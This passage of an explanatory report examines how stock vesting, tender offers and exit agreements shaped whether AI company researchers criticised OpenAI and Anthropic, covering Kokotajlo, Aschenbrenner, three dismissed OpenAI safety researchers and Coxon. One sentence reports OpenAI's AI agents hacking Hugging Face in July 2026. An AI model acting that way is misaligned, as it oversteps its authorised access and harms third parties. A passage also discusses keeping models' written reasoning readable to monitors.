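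Former employees who can't sell also lose money if the company does badly, whatever the cause. Suppose a former OpenAI researcher holds $5 million in stock and publishes evidence that leads regulators to delay a major product. If the share price falls by 10%, she loses $500,000. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, criticised both companies when he resigned. He would face the same risk on any OpenAI stock he still holds.

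For most critics the expected loss is probably small, because one person's warning rarely moves the price of a company valued at close to a trillion dollars. Coxon's resignation came about ten weeks before Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that investors had first expected, but Exame attributes the weak demand to worries about AI spending and its returns. The risk is greater for someone with documents or test results that could lead to a lawsuit or an official investigation, and that person's testimony is also the most useful to the public.

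Ho's case is weak evidence against the idea that holding stock keeps people quiet. He said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued while most of his own wealth may have been in OpenAI shares. His posts reached hundreds of thousands of people during a fall in technology stocks. But they were about money rather than safety, and OpenAI's shares had no daily price for them to affect.

Stock can also make a critic more believable, because people seldom criticize a company they own shares in unless they mean it. This applies only partly to Ho. His OpenAI shares give him a reason to praise the company, but he also has a business reason to point out what its models can't do. He argues that AI models still lack the judgement that good research needs, and his startup plans to sell data for teaching it to them.

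### Sales that make resigning easier

Tender offers also give employees money to live on after they leave. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares in October 2025, for an average of up to $11 million each, and dozens made $30 million. Even the $2 million that OpenAI guaranteed to each holder in 2024 would cover 13 years of spending at $150,000 a year, before tax. Someone with that much money can afford to give up a large unvested grant, take a job at a non-profit or spend a year writing about what they saw.

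Selling also makes a critic's wealth depend less on the company's share price, but sellers miss out on gains if the price then rises, as it did after Anthropic's April 2026 offer. In February, investors had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion for what appears to be the same offer, but staff sold only $4.66 billion. If it was the same offer, many staff chose to keep shares they could have sold.

Anthropic's listing has made far larger sums available. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in stock (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), an average of about $44 million each, though early staff hold far more than recent hires. Former employees can sell on the same early dates as current staff, so an Anthropic researcher can resign now without losing the chance to sell vested stock in the coming months.

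The money from tender offers goes mainly to people with long service, and a researcher in Ho's position gets none. An approaching sale can also keep people in their jobs if they are close to the minimum period or doubt that the company will treat them fairly after they leave. Tender offers may therefore delay some resignations and make others possible later.

Coverage of these offers doesn't report how many sellers later resigned, or whether any did so in protest. A reasonable test would be to compare employees on either side of the two-year mark. In October 2025, some OpenAI employees had just passed it and could sell, while others with nearly the same length of service could not. If cash makes leaving easier, more of the first group should have resigned in the following months. Only OpenAI has the records to check this.

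## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its AI systems approached human abilities. Like anyone who resigns, he gave up his unvested stock. But OpenAI also asked him to sign a contract that would have barred him from ever criticising the company, and under its rules he could lose his vested stock if he didn't sign. He refused, expecting to lose most of what his family owned.

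Former employees gave the contract and related papers to the news site Vox, and OpenAI withdrew the terms within a week of Vox's first article.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI staff held their PPUs through holding companies named Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), units normally vested over four years with a one-year cliff, and holders needed the company's consent to transfer them. When someone left, their unvested units lapsed at once. They also lost their vested units unless they signed a general release of claims, usually a promise not to sue over past events, within 60 days.

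An employee who read those terms on joining would have expected to give up the right to sue. The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff went much further:

- The leaver could never make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. There was no exception for true ones.
- The leaver could never reveal the terms of the release, except to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or close family.
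- The leaver gave up nearly all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.
- The confidentiality agreement that the employee had signed on joining stayed in force.
- If the leaver broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and take back the equity.

In return for signing, departing employees kept their vested units and received nothing else. They could still lose the units if they criticised OpenAI, even years later.

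The release let signers give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations. A signer who thought a model was dangerous could have told a federal agency, but would have risked their stock by telling a journalist.

A court might not have enforced the exit agreement. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that contract law generally doesn't let one side add surprise terms without promising something new in exchange. The commenter had not seen the contracts or checked California law, but the documents fit the argument, since OpenAI offered only stock that the departing employee had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the stock had always depended on signing a release.

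A comment on *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* suggested that leavers could have their own lawyer write a plain general release, deliver it on time and keep their units without promising silence. The wording of the 2023 agreement supports this, because the clause on cancelling units requires only a release of claims. But a leaver who tried it would have risked losing the units if the lawyer had misread that clause. OpenAI dropped the terms before any court had ruled on them.

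### Seven days to decide

Vox reviewed two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, although the holding company's agreement allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to study them, but an OpenAI representative refused, writing that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks. OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book".

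Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a more forgiving initial reaction from someone who writes employment agreements for a living. This person thought anyone who receives equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but found a seven-day deadline seriously wrong because it leaves too little time to consult a lawyer. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone challenged it.

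Most departing employees gave in and signed. When one declined and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him a second set of papers. It no longer claimed that it could cancel his units, but said he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. This threat was harder to fight because the holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. It would also have let OpenAI truthfully claim that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

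### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. By June 2024, he saw a 50% chance that AI would be able to do anything a human can by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. In 2023 he had told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks. He said Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

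He also thought OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval, and some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Once the board learned of the tests, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

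After Kokotajlo resigned, the user simeon_c suggested on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that funders might reward him for not signing the exit agreement. Another user asked how much he had passed up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He asked people not to worry about his family, who he said were doing fine.

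The New York Times put Kokotajlo's vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, and TIME at about $2 million. If it was 85% of his family's wealth, losing it would have left them with $300,000 to $350,000.

Those figures don't include his unvested units. If he received one grant in 2022 on the standard schedule, between a third and a little over half of it had vested by April 2024. At the price behind the New York Times figure, the rest was worth between $1.3 million and $3.4 million, and he would have lost it whether or not he signed the exit agreement.

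After refusing to sign the exit agreement, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he could not reveal internal information. He told the forum only that he had taken on no new obligations.

People on the forum disagreed about whether his freedom to speak was worth so much money. One asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the stock and giving it away. Another replied that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership and policy jobs in AI safety, which were the jobs Kokotajlo might do well. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article pointed out that most of the resulting criticism of OpenAI concerned the contract, and that Kokotajlo had shared little other information the world needed.

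OpenAI's exit agreement was worth exposing, but its secrecy clause had kept people who signed from doing so. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is probably too strong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post, names three other former employees who were not under the agreement, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI never offered it to them.

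### Was only unvested stock at stake?

One LessWrong commenter thought that Kokotajlo must be describing unvested stock, which employees lose when they quit, whatever they sign. That would have been a sensible guess about most companies, which usually offer extra severance pay when they want a signature on exit papers. The commenter later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal" and accepting that the company had made keeping the stock conditional on signing.

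The documents confirm the correction. One clause of the 2023 agreement cancels a leaver's unvested units on departure. A separate clause cancels the remaining units, which are all vested, if the leaver doesn't return a release within 60 days. OpenAI's resignation letter stated this more directly, requiring anyone with vested units to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

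### A price on speaking

The formula for the cost of leaving has no term for this threat, because it is a cost of refusing to sign after leaving. The researcher in the earlier example would have faced these two losses:

| When the researcher leaves | Lost by leaving | Also at risk for refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Month 11, share price unchanged | $4 million | $0 |
| Month 30, share price unchanged | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
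| Month 30, share price tripled | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Month 48, share price unchanged | $0 | $4 million |

As an OpenAI employee's grant vested, resigning meant forfeiting less equity, but speaking out afterward put more at risk. The people who had been at OpenAI longest had the most to lose by speaking, and they were also likely to know the most about the company. Someone who left before the cliff had no vested equity for the company to threaten. A commenter on the canaries post had left OpenAI at that stage and had never been under a non-disparagement agreement.

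Now that OpenAI has ended its vesting cliff, a threat like the one in 2024 would apply to almost everyone who leaves, including new staff.

A well-paid next job reduces the cost of leaving OpenAI but not the cost of refusing to sign the exit agreement, because the leaver gets the new salary either way. Only people with something critical to say bear the cost of refusing. An engineer who has no complaints about OpenAI and is moving to a competitor could sign and lose very little.

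### The reversal

Vox's first article appeared on Friday, May 17, 2024. Earlier that week OpenAI had lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of very powerful AI. One, Jan Leike, waited until Friday to say that safety had taken second place to products. The other, Ilya Sutskever, gave no reason for leaving, according to Business Insider. Vox's article suggested why people who left OpenAI might say so little.

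Altman replied on X the next day, according to Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024). He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. He also invited former employees who had signed the old agreement to contact him, but the offer did not mention people like Kokotajlo who had refused to sign.

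On May 22 Vox published documents signed by executives. Altman had signed the holding company's papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. But Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president for personnel, had signed the letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release.

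Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman knew about the cancellation clause. His signature alone doesn't prove that, because the clause is about fifty pages into the agreement and chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. It is much harder to believe that the company as a whole didn't know, since its representatives were warning departing employees about their equity that spring. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February, yet Vox obtained papers dated April 29 with the same kind of terms.

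OpenAI told its former employees on May 23 that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed one, except where it had also agreed not to disparage them.

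Mowshowitz saw several weaknesses in the promise. OpenAI told some people only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change. The release could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so an email from the personnel department was not enough. The message also left out tender offers, which OpenAI addressed in June by promising to treat current and former employees equally.

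Some releases were narrower than others. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it granted equity, was released from the non-disparagement clause but not from the clause that kept the agreement secret. This person had to ask OpenAI for permission before announcing the release.

### Whether Kokotajlo kept his stock

OpenAI's May 23 promise covered people who had refused to sign the exit agreement, so Kokotajlo should have kept his vested units, and by OpenAI's account he did. It is less clear whether he has sold any of them. Former employees could take part in several later tender offers, but coverage of those offers does not identify him as a seller.

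If he still holds the units, they may now be worth far more. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold between the tender offers of February 2024 and August 2026. A $1.7 million holding that grew in proportion would be worth nearly $17 million, though the new shares OpenAI has issued since would reduce that figure.

Kokotajlo gave up his unvested stock and was prepared to lose the rest, so it is misleading to say simply that he gave up his stock. He made that decision before there was any publicity, when he had good reason to believe OpenAI would carry out its threat. His refusal to sign is strong evidence of how much he valued being able to criticise the company, even though he lost far less than he expected.

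### How many people it kept quiet

The canaries post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreements since 2017, though only five had publicly reported being released at the time. It listed former employees who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including staff at the British and American AI safety institutes, and argued that the public could not trust their judgement of OpenAI if they had promised never to criticise it. The post asked former staff to say publicly if they were free of the agreement, so that silence from others would suggest they were still bound by it.

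Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox articles, thought the release had reached nearly everyone. About six former employees she had spoken to before the change later told her they had been released, and nobody had told her otherwise. She thought most people didn't want to comment on it publicly.

It is also unclear how much the threat to equity influenced the people who signed. One former employee, who later worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on the post that it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their stock. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In their experience, researchers held back mainly because of confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power and a wish to look neutral.

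Jacob Hilton, who had signed and been released, thought OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had ever enforced the agreement. He thought the agreement's effect depended on how each person felt about it, and guessed that some felt quite constrained while others had not noticed the clause.

Both accounts come from people willing to comment publicly after OpenAI backed down. Anyone badly frightened would be less likely to comment, so the accounts probably understate the effect. They do suggest that ending the threat to vested stock would remove only some of the reasons for silence.

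### A right to warn

Kokotajlo later helped organise an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 current and former employees of AI companies published on June 4, 2024. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, Kokotajlo told the New York Times. The only named signatory who still worked at a leading AI company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

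The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems and have only weak duties to share it with governments. Employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, which doesn't help when nobody has yet regulated the risk. The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

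1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with "any vested economic benefit".
2. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

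The first commitment seems to respond to OpenAI's exit papers. Its wording covers both cancelling stock and banning its sale. But it protects only vested stock, so a company could keep the commitment while giving an outspoken employee no further grants.

The fourth principle went furthest, because it would have protected people who broke confidentiality. The signatories accepted that employees should first use a proper anonymous process once their company had one, but until then they should be free to go to the public. A company might still object that this lets individual employees decide when to reveal its secrets. The signatories were asking companies to accept that employees would sometimes decide wrongly, because staying silent about a real danger could be worse.

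OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, and its response did not adopt the four commitments. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

### Terms at AI companies since 2024

In mid-2024 a LessWrong post, citing private information, alleged that Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements in return for money. The post did not accuse Anthropic of withholding vested stock. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had routinely put such clauses in its severance agreements, was now removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He said Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity.

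A person who turns down that kind of severance agreement gives up money the company never owed them. Staying free to speak still costs them money, but much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose, and the amount doesn't grow with every month of service.

Some of OpenAI's older non-disparagement agreements probably remain in force, because when the company released former employees from theirs in 2024, it excluded agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Piper said that Sutskever had such an agreement and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. If she is right, the heads of one leading AI company may still be contractually barred from disparaging another. These agreements are less one-sided than the standard exit agreement, but they still keep well-informed people from criticising the company.

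There is no good evidence that any AI company made vested stock depend on silence in 2025 or 2026, but it would be hard for outsiders to find out. Current exit papers are mostly private, and an agreement like OpenAI's would forbid signers from revealing its terms. The public behaviour of staff is some guide. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in the autumn of 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. But he was a current employee at the time, and exit agreements apply to people who leave.

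OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues soon afterwards, and all three criticised it publicly within days, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). This suggests that they had not signed anything like the 2024 release, though OpenAI may still have asked them to, because the old rules would have given them 60 days to decide. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. OpenAI's 2024 reversal had left in place the confidentiality rules that staff accept when they join.

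## Dismissed rather than resigned: Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three OpenAI researchers in 2026

In April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, shortly before any of his stock would have vested. Around the start of October 2026 it dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom had been pressing for more caution about AI. Dismissal normally ends vesting just as resignation does, so employees who stay and object also risk losing their unvested stock.

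### Losing stock without resigning

If the researcher in the earlier example has a twelve-month cliff and the company dismisses her in month 11, she loses the same $4 million grant she would have lost by resigning then. But she could have delayed a resignation until the day after a vesting date, and she can't choose the date of a dismissal. If the company accuses her of leaking, competitors may also hesitate to hire her, so her next job may pay less.

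An employee who objects from within risks losing her unvested stock but, unlike one who resigns, may keep it. If the researcher loses her job in month 30, after the share price has tripled, she loses $3 million more than another AI company would make up. A complaint to the board therefore costs her $30,000 on average if she thinks it adds one percentage point to her chance of dismissal, and $300,000 if she thinks it adds ten. She has to guess the increase, and her best evidence is what happened to the last person who complained.

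### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended his job at a foundation funded by FTX's founder. The only detailed account of his dismissal is his own, in Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 podcast interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) or key algorithms. He gave it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said managers were very unhappy about this, apparently because the board then pressed them on security. HR gave him a formal warning, and he said its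 representative told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

In the spring of 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI, his and his team's loyalty to the company, and his actions in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a staff letter demanding that the board resign. OpenAI searched his files and messages, spoke to some of his colleagues and dismissed him.

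News reports at the time said OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner said his leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached human-level AI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The company had already announced a four-year plan for the Superalignment team, so he didn't think the dates were secret. OpenAI also complained that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders and had been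 unforthcoming because he did not at first remember who had received the document.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the document alone would have earned him only a warning, and that it was dismissing him because he already had one over the memo. The dismissal could be ordinary discipline for a second offence, but it relied on a warning for telling the board, which oversees the managers, about a security problem. If that warning was unjustified, the dismissal was too.

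Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked about the interview. In July 2024 OpenAI told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. He conceded to Patel that he could have been more diplomatic and that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him. He also said the company had promoted him a few months earlier.

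### A million dollars for a signature

Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI dismissed him "right before my cliff". OpenAI therefore owed him no stock, but it offered him the equity anyway if he signed an exit agreement. He valued it at close to a million dollars and turned it down. If that was the quarter of his grant due at the cliff, the whole grant was worth nearly $4 million, about the same as in the invented example.

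Kokotajlo risked losing stock he had already earned when he refused the standard exit agreement, whereas Aschenbrenner refused an offer of stock he had not earned. Aschenbrenner himself called it "pretty rough" to make vested stock depend on a promise of silence, but thought a severance agreement might be different.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, accepted that OpenAI had at least offered Aschenbrenner something real in return for signing. He still thought the offer was terrible public policy and suspected that OpenAI had dismissed him before the cliff to gain leverage. He may be right, but the timing is weak evidence. OpenAI's exit terms in April 2024 also let it threaten vested stock, so it would have had much the same leverage a month later. Companies also have an ordinary reason to decide before the cliff whether to keep an employee they have doubts about, because a quarter of the grant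 vests if they wait.

OpenAI's May 2024 promise to former employees covered only vested units, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*, and Aschenbrenner had none. If he had signed in April, he would probably have kept the stock and been free of the non-disparagement clause by his June interview, but he could not have known that when he refused.

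Two months after his dismissal, Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI, and he then started a hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). Few people who lose a job over an alleged leak could count on doing as well.

OpenAI has since ended its vesting cliff, so someone dismissed at the same point would already own most of the stock that the company offered Aschenbrenner for signing.

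### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate, with Korbak as its main technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

All three had recently raised concerns. Balesni and Korbak wanted to preserve researchers' ability to read the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer, which is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. They feared that new designs would let models think for longer but write down less of their reasoning. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni had discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Wang had signed a public petition for slower AI development.

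On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outside researcher.

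Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and had helped METR with its investigation. He denies giving The Information anything confidential. A week after the phone searches, OpenAI dismissed all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

Each of them gave a different account of why they were dismissed. The table combines what they told the Journal with their posts on X, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and other news reports.

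| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets, and he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, and opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

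OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR, which conflicts with what Korbak says he heard in his meeting. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, but did not explain what the problem was.

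### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had talked to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, make sure people can still monitor its most advanced models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In the parts of the letter that reporters quoted, they did not ask for their jobs back. They were blunter in their separate posts, where Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

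OpenAI agreed with the recommendations but disputed the account of the dismissals. Its public reply appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They did not describe it, because they generally keep employment matters private. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

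The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR has not come true so far. OpenAI later said it had run a trial in which staff from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

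### Their unvested stock

Neither OpenAI nor the three researchers have said publicly what happened to their stock. Journalists have not reported the size of their grants or whether OpenAI offered them anything for signing exit papers. Under the usual rules, they would have kept their vested stock and lost the rest.

Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after working together on a 2025 paper about monitoring AI models' reasoning, so they had been there for less than 21 months when they were dismissed. On a standard four-year schedule, more than half of any equity granted when they joined was probably still unvested.

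The sums could be large. Suppose an employee received a $4 million grant in autumn 2025, when OpenAI was valued at $500 billion, and lost the job a year later. At the August 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the 36 instalments the employee had not received would be worth about $5.1 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

### Retaliation or misconduct

Aschenbrenner and Balesni had both objected to something at OpenAI, and both had sent outside researchers a safety document after removing what they considered secret. Both believed OpenAI's normal practice allowed this, but OpenAI accused them of mishandling information.

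An employer that wanted to punish a critic might well use a vague confidentiality rule to do it. But safety researchers at an AI company know valuable secrets and talk to outsiders more than most colleagues, so they are more likely to break such a rule, by accident or on purpose. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in June 2024 that leading AI companies had long let employees voice worries about the technology in public, provided they didn't share confidential information.

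Publicly opposing OpenAI's direction was evidently not enough to get employees fired, which counts in the company's favour. The three researchers wrote that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in July 2026 for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, and there are no reports of the company dismissing them in large numbers. But few of the 400 can have been working closely with outside auditors, as Korbak and Balesni were, so their experience is weak evidence about the risks of doing that.

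Better evidence would come from employees who did the same things but held no opinions that bothered managers. Aschenbrenner says staff often sent safety ideas to outsiders for comment. If OpenAI knew of this and punished only him, that would suggest retaliation. In 2026 the security team also questioned other employees about the leak. It would help to know what they had done and why they kept their jobs, but only OpenAI has that information. Because the messages to Greenblatt disappeared, neither side can use them to show what the researchers told him.

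The public evidence doesn't establish whether either dismissal was retaliation. Aschenbrenner's case looks more troubling because he says OpenAI named the memo as a reason for firing him, but he is the only source for that claim.

### The effect on colleagues

Even without knowing who is right, an employee deciding whether to raise a concern knows that three people who spoke up lost their jobs and probably millions of dollars in unvested stock. If they did something outrageous, she could object safely, but she can't tell because OpenAI won't explain what they did. She could reasonably raise her estimate of the risk of being fired from one percentage point to several, which in the example above adds tens of thousands of dollars to the expected cost of a complaint.

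Korbak, who has an interest in the dispute, told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Mowshowitz noted that current staff had said nothing publicly about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, or unwilling to discuss people they knew in a dispute they couldn't judge. Mowshowitz expected people to speak less freely whichever side was telling the truth.

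OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its findings, since doing so could expose secrets or invite a lawsuit. It could still write clear rules for working with outside safety groups, as the letter asked, so that staff know how to stay out of trouble. That would not require revealing anything about the three researchers. Anthropic did something similar when it gave METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and told those employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models.

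## Jacob Coxon and other researchers who resigned from 2024 to 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Unlike them, he could choose when to leave, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. His posts on X explaining why reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The stock he gave up became part of the story because it seemed to show that he meant what he wrote.

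### Three years at OpenAI, four months at Anthropic

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from text, images and code. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic. He has said its reputation for putting safety first drew him there, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but still had what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

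A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year settled Coxon's decision to resign. He had assumed that governments would step in if AI progress became dangerous, but he told New York Magazine that some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time and thought international cooperation even less likely. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) summarizes the magazine's interviews with former AI company staff in Chinese.

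In his posts, he accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. According to Nolan, he wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first".

He resigned because he worried that competition would later force Anthropic to cut corners. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he did not accuse it of any other specific failure, so outsiders had no incident to check.

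### What he gave up

Coxon told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay six months before any stock vests. He left after four months and, by his own account, kept no stock. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he resigned before his shares "fully vested", which could also describe someone who had kept some of them.

Coxon has not disclosed the size of his grant, which may have been much larger or smaller than the $4 million in the earlier example. The researcher in that example, whose stock vested over 48 months, would have earned about $333,000 of it after four months, and $500,000 would have vested at six months. If Anthropic had set the number of shares in May at the April tender price of $25.91, that $500,000 would have been worth about $1.6 million at the November IPO price of $83. It would have been worth less if the company had used a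 higher price in May.

The stock also looked likely to become easy to sell soon, because Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October. It listed in November, shortly after he would have reached six months, so if he had stayed until then he would probably have owned shares in a public company.

The rest of Coxon's grant was for future work, so how much he lost by resigning depends on what his next job pays. He plans to work for a non-profit, perhaps one that does AI safety research, and it is unlikely to pay him in stock.

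### Why losing money can make a warning more credible

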